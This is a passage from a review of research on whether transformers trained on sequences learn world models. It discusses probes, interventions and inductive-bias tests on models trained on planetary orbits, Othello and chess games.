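The Newtonian state of a planet and its star consists of six numbers: two for relative position, two for relative velocity and two for the masses. Each of the 100 datasets contained 100 sequences, with one point in each sequence labelled with a weighted sum of these numbers. The transformer's points fell far from the diagonal, meaning that it made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

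### Five false laws of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict force vectors. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points in the orbits of our solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

A larger experiment used only the magnitude of the force. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 9,000 systems of one star and one planet and tested it on another 1,000. They then applied symbolic regression to five samples of the predictions (they call each sample a "galaxy"). In symbolic regression, a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

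| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When the researchers replaced the transformer with an oracle that looked up the two most similar labelled states, symbolic regression found the true law for all five samples.

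The experiment is good evidence that the transformer's forces follow no simple law, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion of Vafa, Chang and colleagues that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples are random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and a single fine-tuned model made all the predictions, so its rule can't have changed between samples. The formulas probably differ because no short formula fits the predictions well and the search settles on a different bad one each time.

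The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so a transformer that sees only positions can hardly infer that mass. Two features of the study reduce this concern. The fine-tuning data included the force at two points of every test orbit. Since only the distance changes along a single orbit, the model could in principle have inferred the force at the other points. The researchers also trained a second transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move. It did about as badly on the probe, and symbolic regression on its forces gave m₁/exp(r), which, like Newton's force, falls with distance.

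General language models did little better. Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, a planet's positions at 450 times and the force magnitude at ten of them. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law.

A model can find Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data if it starts with more physics built in. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a network trained on observed trajectories of the Sun, planets and moons. The network already contained Newton's second and third laws of motion, and its design ensured that shifting or rotating the whole system would not change the physics. Symbolic regression on the trained network then gave the correct law of gravitation, and refitting with that law gave nearly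 exact masses for the bodies. The result doesn't show how much of this physics needs to be built in.

### How binning destroys nearness

According to Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, the answer is very little. They trace the transformer's failure to three general properties of its design, starting with the binning. Each bin has its own embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model, and these vectors start at random values. Two neighbouring bins are at first no more related than two bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

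Liu and colleagues examined the embeddings of the transformer that Vafa, Chang and colleagues had released. The best linear probe could predict a bin's position from its embedding with an R² of only about 0.86 for both x and y. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's predicted positions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant. The embeddings had preserved the rough layout but not the detail within each quadrant.

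To see what determines the quality of this map, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, points along sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the shortfall from a perfect map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and the model needs about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. Adding embedding dimensions improved the quality up to about eight dimensions, after which it levelled off.

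The formula does not extend to the full-sized experiment. With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it would give a shortfall of about one ten-millionth, but the measured shortfall was 0.14. Liu and colleagues did find that, with 7,000 bins, improvement slows sharply as the data increases to 100 million tokens. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more than adding dimensions, but fewer bins means wider bins, which limits the precision of predictions.

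Liu and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" because a model needs accurate positions to work out distances and forces. The same transformer predicted the next position almost perfectly, so its later layers must have had precise information about positions, even if a linear probe can't find it in the embeddings. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored nonlinearly. The poor embeddings may have made a force law harder to learn, but they don't show that the model couldn't compute distances.

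### Continuous coordinates, noise and a short memory

The obvious fix is to replace the bins with numerical coordinates and train the model to minimise the squared error of the next position. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to error accumulation. When a model generates an orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors can grow until the planet falls into the Sun or flies off to infinity. Bins limit this growth because they restrict the model to a finite set of outputs.

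Training on slightly wrong inputs makes the model more robust. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions but kept the correct next position as the target:

loss = Σ ‖ rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀) ‖²

Here rᵢ is the position at step i, f is the model, εᵢ is random noise and σ sets its size. They tested this on simulated orbits of a single planet, giving each model 50 positions and letting it generate the next 50. Moderate noise (σ = 0.1) worked best. Continuous coordinates beat the best choice of bins at every training set size when the noise was well chosen. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, which fits what Vafa, Chang and colleagues had found.

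These repairs improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to shorten the context, the number of past positions that the model can use. In Newton's mechanics, two recent positions are enough, because they give the planet's location and approximate velocity. For a short time step Δt and a star of mass M,

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − Δt² · GM rₜ / ‖rₜ‖³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. The researchers trained models with different context lengths. They used linear probes to look for the gravitational force and for the geometry of the ellipse, described by its long and short axes and a vector that points to where the planet comes closest to the star. The table shows approximate R² for the best layer.

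| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the models shifted steadily from computing a force to fitting an ellipse as the context grew longer. Liu and colleagues call the long-context models Keplerian and the short-context ones Newtonian. The Keplerian models made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. Training for accuracy alone therefore does not favor the force when the context is long.

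The result for short contexts is partly to be expected, because the equation above can be rearranged to give the force as a weighted sum of three positions, two that the model receives and one that it has to predict. If the activations contain the inputs and an accurate prediction, a linear probe can recover the force almost automatically. The simulations also fix GM at 1, so the force per unit of mass depends only on the planet's current position. The probe result therefore shows that the model computes what the task requires, but it is weak evidence that the model has discovered a general law.

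For orbits, Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes alone. Interventions, which change the hidden states to see whether the outputs change predictably, would give stronger evidence. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers Model Physics?*, added interventions when they studied transformers trained on a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. They concluded that the transformers use a known numerical method, the matrix exponential, which multiplies the current position and velocity by a fixed matrix to get the next ones.

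### Ellipses as a world model

Liu and colleagues present the ellipse-fitting models as a failure to understand. They describe such a model as "merely fitting complex curves to historical data" and contrast it with one that finds the governing mechanism. Liu's 2026 essay about the same work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, is more generous. He points out that people can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, and that several world models can fit the same phenomena equally well. On this view, the transformer has a valid world model, which is Kepler's.

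The essay's position is more convincing for these simulated worlds. Fitting an ellipse is also different from fitting an arbitrary curve. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary machines that predict where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws smooth curves through Mars's past longitudes and latitudes. The other works out where Earth and Mars are on their orbits, then calculates the direction from Earth to Mars. Its few adjustable numbers describe a real orbit, and the sky positions follow from them.

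For a star of known mass, a planet's ellipse, direction of travel and place on the ellipse determine its position and velocity, and vice versa. A model that tracks these three things can therefore distinguish every state that affects the planet's future path. It would count as a faithful world model under the definition used here, provided that it also worked for unfamiliar orbits. Those orbits would also be ellipses, because planets in these simulations don't attract one another. But three bodies of similar mass generally don't follow ellipses. Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, if the aim is a model that learns Newton's physics.

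Vafa, Chang and colleagues have a more demanding aim. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes a team member saying that a foundation model should "have a world model to adapt to any possible task". Newton's ideas adapt in this way and Kepler's don't. But this aim concerns usefulness for new problems, and a model can fall short of it while representing its training world correctly.

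The inductive bias probe can also lower a model's score because of how the model represents the state. The simple form of the probe considers only whether inputs share a state, so the encoding doesn't matter. In the version for orbits, the labels are weighted sums of Newton's quantities, and the oracle is biased towards functions that are simple in those terms. A model that represented the same state in terms of the orbit's ellipse would be biased towards different functions, so it could extrapolate differently from the oracle without losing any information.

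These results do not show that the original transformer fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues tested its embeddings, but they looked for ellipses and forces in new models, trained on continuous coordinates from one-planet systems with a fixed star mass and a single time step. They also did not repeat the test that the original had failed. They did not run the inductive bias probe on the repaired models, fine-tune them to predict forces or apply symbolic regression to the results. They showed that force can be read from the activations of a short-context model trained on simpler systems. The new models also predict numbers instead of assigning probabilities to tokens, so they are not strictly evidence about next-token training.

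### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

In another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) accept the original training but dispute the test. They argue that fine-tuning overwrites the physics that the model had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but left the trained model unchanged and fitted a linear probe for force to the activations of its tenth layer. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true force on 50 test sets with unfamiliar physical parameters.

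| Method | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 82% |

Force is evidently much easier to read from the unchanged model than from the raw coordinates. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning altered the deeper layers most, and that speed and distance became harder to read from the neurons that changed most. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That criticism applies to the force-vector experiment on our own solar system, but not to the experiment that produced the five false laws, for which Vafa, Chang and colleagues drew star masses from half to five times the Sun's. The comparison may also favour the probe, because Internò and colleagues trained it on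 10,000 trajectories, while the original force-vector fine-tuning used eight.

Their claim to have recovered Newton's law is less well supported than the correlation. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output was 0.1/r² plus nested sine functions, which they treat as noise. The formula doesn't contain the product of the masses. The probe also did badly on some real planets, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus and an error of about 70% for Uranus.

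A linear probe tests whether the activations contain information about force, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the model uses that information when it learns a new task from a few labels. A model could fail the second test because fine-tuning erased the information, so failure doesn't show that the model never had it. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that anyone who denies that a model has a robust world model should either examine its internals or explain why their behavioural test reveals all its capabilities. Still, people use pretrained models by fine-tuning them, and information about force is of little use to them if fine-tuning erases it.

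Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, come closest to testing repairs with the original method. They kept next-token training, 7,000 bins and a transformer of about the same size, but used only 100,000 one-planet trajectories. They added physical structure in several ways. Some models also learned to predict angular momentum or force. Others used each planet's movement relative to its star, and a "pairwise" version proposed the next movement from the bodies' distances and relative motion. A temporal term, resembling next-latent prediction, trained the model to predict how its hidden state for a planet would change as the planet moved.

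To measure what the models could learn about force, Christou and colleagues gave each one a new output layer and fine-tuned it on the eight planets at two time steps, with 25 force labels per orbit. The last column below is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Training | Forecast error (AU²) | Force direction |
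|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| With angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| With force | 4.88 | 0.28 |
| Relative coordinates | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative coordinates and temporal term | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Of the models in the table, the one with the best forecasts was the worst at predicting the direction of the force, and the model that had already been trained to predict force did worse than the one trained only on the next token. Using relative coordinates with the temporal term improved the predicted direction most, though the resulting cosine of 0.54 still corresponds to an error of 57 degrees. When orbits with strong forces were given more weight, this model also had a larger overall error in the force vectors than the plain one. The force results come from a single training run of each model, and the forecast errors are averages over three runs that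 sometimes differed widely.

Christou and colleagues also tried linear probes on four of their unchanged models, and their results conflict with those of Internò and colleagues. The probes' errors in predicting acceleration were about 99% as large as the errors from always predicting zero. The scoring could explain part of the conflict, since a correlation ignores errors of scale, but the predicted directions were also poor, with cosines of about 0.2. A more plausible reason is that Internò and colleagues trained their transformer on 100 times as many trajectories.

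## Othello: one game, conflicting tests

In Othello, a single move can change squares all over the board, so a model has more to keep track of than a car's position. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs then change colour, and discs never leave the board. The record of a game is a list of up to 60 squares, such as C5 or D6. It omits the discs' colours and which discs turned over, so a model has to work these out from the order of the moves.

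Some experiments suggest that a transformer trained on such lists has an accurate internal board, and others that it relies on rules of thumb.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained two versions of Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer. One used about 140,000 championship games between people, with a fifth held back for testing. The other used 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The synthetic model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship model's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

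To check that the model wasn't recalling memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. This rules out memorised sequences as the explanation, but the model could still be using rules of thumb that work after any opening.

Linear probes failed to read each square reliably as black, white or empty, getting at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong on the model trained on synthetic games and 9.4% on the model trained on championship games. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so training evidently made the board much easier to read.

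For the intervention, Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as a different colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, which could otherwise restore the original board from earlier information. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most probable moves, counting each wrong inclusion and each omission as an error. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12.

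In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered boards, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned to respond to these boards from examples, so its later layers must apply rules for legal moves that still work on unfamiliar boards.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes' failure depended on how the researchers had labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) took the same synthetic model and labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black and white. Always guessing the most common colour for each square at each stage of the game is right on 62%.

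The new labels, "mine" and "yours," suit the game because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. No weighted sum of "mine" and "Black to move" can express that rule, so a linear probe for black and white fails even if the network encodes every disc correctly as mine or yours.

The linear representation also makes interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a square by adding a vector to the activations x at each layer,

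x′ = x + αd

where d is the probe's direction for the new contents of the square and α sets the strength. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

It is easy to compute which squares are occupied, because they appear in the list of moves. After the first attention module, a probe can identify empty squares with 98.9% accuracy. The colours of the discs are harder to compute because they depend on the order of play. A person would update the board after every move, but a transformer that worked this way would need about 60 layers, one for each move. Othello-GPT has eight, so it must combine information from many moves at once.

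Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't fit a simple sequence in which the model computes the board and then the moves. They compared the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the model's top predictions matched the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. The decoded board also became less accurate late in the game.

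By then most squares are full, and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so the model may be able to find them with simpler rules. But interventions still worked after move 30, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for predicting moves, or that it makes a rough guess in early layers and later refines it using the board state.

### Smaller networks and other language models

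A linear probe can recover most of the Othello board even from a one-layer transformer. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained networks with one to eight layers on synthetic games. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of an eight-layer network, where it was right on 91% of squares.

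To test whether the networks used this information, Hazineh and colleagues chose two possible moves from the same position. They fed in the second move, changed the activations to encode the board after the first, and checked whether the network then made predictions as if the first had been played. This worked in the middle layers of networks with four or eight layers, mostly early in the game. It failed in one-layer networks, and the researchers conclude that shallow networks don't use the board to choose moves.

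That conclusion may be too strong. A one-layer network has only one step after its layer, which turns activations into probabilities. Interventions on the last two layers of the eight-layer network also failed, although the probes there were almost perfect. The network has apparently computed the moves by then, so changing the represented board no longer affects them. The same could be true of the one-layer network.

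*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic set, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. On the full championship set, error rates ranged from 3.3% to 13.7%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, especially when there were few games to learn from.

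Yuan and Søgaard also had the models produce two moves in a row. Error rates rose to 2.8–6.2% on synthetic games and 22–37% on championship games. The increase on synthetic games is odd because a legal first move leaves the model with another ordinary random game, so the second move should be about as reliable as the first. Some of the increase may come from how the models generated the pair.

Yuan and Søgaard's main evidence for a world model is that different networks learn similar representations, which they consider stronger evidence than the earlier probes. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and after alignment the similarity was mostly between 70% and 97%. However, the aligned models had learned from only 20,000 games each, and on synthetic games, such models still produced illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. The alignment shows that the networks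 represent games in similar ways, but it doesn't compare those representations with the true board, so the networks could share the same errors.

### Hundreds of local rules

None of these experiments shows how Othello-GPT works out the board. In 2024, a team of interpretability researchers published interim results from an attempt to reverse-engineer it. They found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, and concluded that the network most likely has no more systematic method, though they could not rule one out. Vafa, Chang and colleagues cite this finding, often called a "bag of heuristics", to support their own results.

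One rule concerns the fourth row. If the opponent has just played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, the network shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The reasoning would be that A4 probably trapped B4 and C4 against an opposing disc on D4. Whether this is right depends on what was there before:

| B4, C4 and D4 before the move | After the opponent plays A4 | Is "theirs" right for B4 and C4? |
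|---|---|---|
| mine, mine, theirs | theirs, theirs, theirs | yes |
| theirs, theirs, mine | no change | yes |
| mine, mine, empty | no change | no |

In the last case, A4 must have been legal because it trapped discs in another direction. The rule still fires and pushes the network's estimates for B4 and C4 toward the wrong colours. The researchers saw the network take longer to settle on the right colours in such cases, but later layers corrected the errors. Across many games, its estimates for individual squares rose and fell from layer to layer, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were adding up.

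Other neurons responded mainly to the move number. Corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game and often legal later, so the move number helps predict legal moves without any knowledge of the board. This is a shortcut in the strict sense because it depends on how games usually develop.

The second half of the computation, from the board to the legal moves, looks different. A move is legal if an unbroken line of opposing discs runs from that square to one of the player's own. Each square has between 15 and 18 such patterns, for a total of 1,036. The team found 610 neurons that detect groups of these patterns almost perfectly. In just three layers, neurons that each raise or lower the score of a single move covered about 75% of the patterns.

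These detectors are local, but together their 1,036 patterns are the full rule for legal moves, written out square by square, rather than a set of heuristics. A network that checked all of them would never be wrong. It would also work on boards that no game can produce, which is what Li, Hopkins and colleagues found. The unreliable rules are mainly in the first half of the network, where it works out the colours. Switching off a pattern neuron usually changed the probability of its move by only one or two percentage points, so no single detector seems essential.

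### Synthetic games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to the two networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained. The compression test checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two move orders that lead to the same board.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
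| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model's compression score is impressive for such a strict test. But the pairs come from 1,000 random games, and two random games rarely reach the same board after the opening. The test therefore covers early-game boards, although the continuations run to the end of the game.

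The championship model's score of zero exaggerates its failure. Expert games, like the shortest taxi routes, omit most legal options, so even an ideal predictor would give many legal moves very low probabilities. Tiny differences in probability can then put a move above the threshold after one history and below it after another. The test boards also come from random games, which are very different from the games in the model's training data.

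Vafa and colleagues also repeated the detour test, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They replaced some of the model's moves with random or adversarial legal ones. The table gives the share of games in which all of the model's own moves were legal.

| Network | Kind of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | random | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
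| Championship games | adversarial | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic games | random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic games | adversarial | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each of 60 moves, about 55% of games would have no detours. The championship model finished 66% of games legally, so perhaps a quarter of the games with a detour stayed legal to the end. The first column is weak evidence of how well the model learned the rules, because a model that always plays its top-ranked move from the opening position produces the same game every time.

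The championship model evidently hasn't learned the rules well enough to handle unusual play. Still, a probe could recover the state of more than 90% of squares from its activations. A board that is 90% right has about six wrong squares, and one wrong disc can make an illegal move look legal.

The synthetic model succeeds throughout this test, but it was trained only on games of random moves. As with the taxi routes, the test is far outside one model's training distribution and close to the other's, in this case the synthetic model's.

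### Coin-toss labels and boards with the same moves

The inductive bias probe gave a much less favourable result, even for networks trained on synthetic games. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million of these games, then fine-tuned copies of each to predict labels assigned to boards by coin toss. On the rescaled scores below, 1 is perfect. "Untrained" networks were fine-tuned without first being trained on games.

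| Network | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, trained | Distinguishing state, untrained | Distinguishing state, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Next-token training did not make the transformer more likely to give the same label to histories with the same board, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The other four networks also got worse at telling different boards apart, but they became more likely to label histories with the same board alike. The transformer's scores after training are ordinary, but its score of 0.71 with no training on Othello is unusual.

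The lower scores for distinguishing boards may partly reflect a good representation of the board. If a network represents the board square by square, as the linear probes suggest, two boards that differ in one disc have similar activations. A copy fine-tuned on only 100 examples will then tend to give them the same label. That would be sensible for most questions about Othello, but these labels were assigned by coin toss, so similar boards often had different labels. The test boards were also unusually alike because they came from 210 openings that were all reorderings of the same ten moves. The researchers chose these openings to stop networks from scoring well by recognising which moves had been played. None of this explains why the transformer sometimes gave different labels to histories with the same board.

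Next-token training looks much more useful on tasks with meaningful labels. Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to identify which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer was right 96% of the time if it had first been trained to predict moves and 75% of the time if it hadn't. On whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 97% and 86%. Training on moves first improved all five networks on every task of this kind, so it must have taught them a good deal about the board.

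Vafa, Chang and colleagues then tested whether the networks relied on next-token coarsening instead of the exact board. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, and the other networks showed the same pattern. Coarsening would produce this gap, but boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so general similarity could explain some of the gap.

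A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Networks trained on the moves of a million games were fine-tuned to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the true one. Random mistakes would probably not have this effect, since changing a single square in the intervention experiments altered the list of legal moves by two or three entries on average. The networks seem to get the squares that matter for the next move right first.

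Some of these mistakes may be harmless. If the row, column and diagonals through a disc have no empty squares, no future move can trap that disc or use it to trap others, so its colour affects the final score but not which moves are legal. Under the definition of state used here, two boards that differ only in the colour of such a disc are the same state. These discs become more common as the board fills up, which may help explain why the boards Nanda and colleagues read from the model became less accurate late in the game.

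Other mistakes concern discs that don't affect the next move but will matter later. A person who kept one running picture of the board would eventually misjudge which moves were legal because of these mistakes. A transformer has access to the whole list of moves at every turn, so it can wait to work out a disc's colour until the next move depends on it. A network could therefore predict legal moves almost perfectly throughout a game without ever representing the whole board correctly, which would make it a poor starting point for a task that needs all 64 squares.

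### One network, two sets of rules

All these networks learned a single game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same size on mixtures of two games, with 20 million random games from each. They combined ordinary Othello with three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour.
- DelFlank has a different starting position. A move is legal next to any of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear.
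- Iago has the same rules as Othello, but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares.

Networks trained on two games predicted each almost as well as networks trained on only one. Separate linear probes for each game tested whether the networks represented one board or two. Intervening in one game with the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using the matching probe. The probe directions for NoMidFlip were almost the same as those for Othello, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The Iago directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same procedure. The networks therefore represent both games in a common format, even when the squares have different names.

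A shared format creates a problem when a list of moves is legal in two games but leads to different boards. If s is the history and g₁ and g₂ are the games, the best possible prediction for move x is

P(x | s) = P(g₁ | s) · L₁(x) / N₁ + P(g₂ | s) · L₂(x) / N₂

where L is 1 if the move is legal in that game and 0 if it isn't, and N is the number of legal moves. The network has to estimate which game it is in and combine the moves from both boards.

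In the mixture of Othello and NoMidFlip, Chawla and colleagues traced this to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. It adds a signal on the squares where the two games' boards are likely to differ, and an attention head passes the signal on. They tested the circuit on ambiguous histories, using moves legal in only one of the games. Normally, 48% of the probability on these moves went to those legal in Othello. Pushing the circuit towards Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. The network therefore has a largely shared representation of the board and separate information about the rules.

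The mixture with DelFlank gave a different result. DelFlank allows so many more games that a random one almost never stays legal in Othello for long. Of 20 million DelFlank training games, only about 19 would still be legal Othello after ten moves. When a longer history was legal in both games, the network treated it as Othello. In these cases, the DelFlank probe was right on only 67% of squares, while the Othello probe was right on 99%.

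This is good prediction, because such a history almost certainly comes from an Othello game. But the network therefore stops accurately tracking a world it otherwise models well when a legal history from that world is unusual enough. Next-token training rewards a model for representing each world only to the extent that the world is likely to have produced the sequence. The experiments cover one network size, equal mixtures and a single training run per model, so it is unclear how the result would change with many sets of rules or a very uneven mixture.

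### Do local rules add up to a world model?

The sharpest conflict is between the compression score of 0.98 and the score of 0.70 for respecting state, since both tests measure whether a network treats histories with the same board alike. Both scores can be right, partly because the tests measure different outputs. The compression test checks which moves the original network accepts, while the inductive bias probe fine-tunes the network and checks how it handles labels unrelated to moves. A network could compute the right moves from the board and still keep traces of the move order in its activations, which a fine-tuned copy could then use.

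The tests also used different networks. The compression score comes from the eight-layer synthetic model, whose top move was illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues measured inductive bias in a new 12-layer transformer, which was wrong about once in 1,000. The studies don't report both scores for either network, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the tests and how much from the networks.

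The probes and the local rules are easier to reconcile, because a network can build a correct board from hundreds of small rules. Probes show that the middle layers contain a nearly correct board, interventions show that later layers use it, and the reverse-engineering work examines how the network builds it.

Such a network has a faithful world model only if its rules always give the right answer. If they do, it meets the definition used here, which concerns how a model treats histories and states and doesn't require a short algorithm. The rules would be a parallel shortcut, but a network with eight layers has to take some shortcut of that kind to process 60 moves. A list of rules for particular squares misses the general idea of a line and would be useless on a 10 × 10 board, but that board is a different world, with tokens the network has never seen.

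The rules that the 2024 team found are sometimes wrong individually. The network depends on other rules to correct the one about A4 when it is wrong, and training only ensures that these corrections work for the kinds of games that random play produces. The later stage, from board to moves, has passed a test on impossible boards, but the earlier stage, from moves to board, hasn't had as demanding a test. The adversarial detours come closest, and the synthetic model still made an illegal move in 1% to 4% of those games. On this evidence, it is very nearly a faithful world model for random Othello, with the occasional failures one would expect from rules that correct one another only most of the time. Searching for legal games in which the rules fail would be a much better test than sampling more random games, which would find such failures slowly.

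## Chess: searching for legal games that produce illegal moves

Researchers have tested chess models with a program that searches for legal moves that will draw an illegal reply. Othello models have not yet been tested this way. Legality in chess can depend on the whole position. A king may not move to an attacked square, and no piece may move if that would expose its own king to attack. The state also includes facts that the board doesn't show, such as whether a king has moved and so lost the right to castle.

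### Early evidence that models track the board

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, found a way to check a model's board state without training a probe. They wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, so "f1b5" moves whatever stands on f1 to b5. Given a game record followed by "f1", the model predicts a destination for the piece on f1. If that piece is a bishop and the model predicts g1, it has predicted a move for the wrong kind of piece, because a bishop can't move sideways.

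Transformers with 12 layers were trained on up to 200,000 games and tested at least 50 moves into new ones. Given a piece to move, the model trained on the most games predicted a legal destination 97.7% of the time when the player actually moved that piece next, but only 91.9% of the time when it was another piece that could have moved. With 15,000 training games, the figures were 74.0% and 65.5%. Moving one of the other pieces was often pointless, so the training games contained few such moves.

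Toshniwal and colleagues also limited each layer's attention to the latest 50 tokens. The share of predicted moves that were legal fell from 97.7% to 95.8% with 200,000 training games, and from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000. Losing access to older moves would have made little difference to a model that carried the current position forward, so the drop suggests that the transformers were partly reconstructing the board from the game record at each move.

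In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the Othello model trained on championship games did badly because it had too few games. He trained chess models on 16 million human games from Lichess, 120 times as many. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, processed the games one character at a time. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

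High accuracy per square can still leave many boards with errors, as a reader argues in *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. At 99.6% accuracy per square, the average board has about 0.26 wrong squares, so as many as a quarter of the boards could contain an error.

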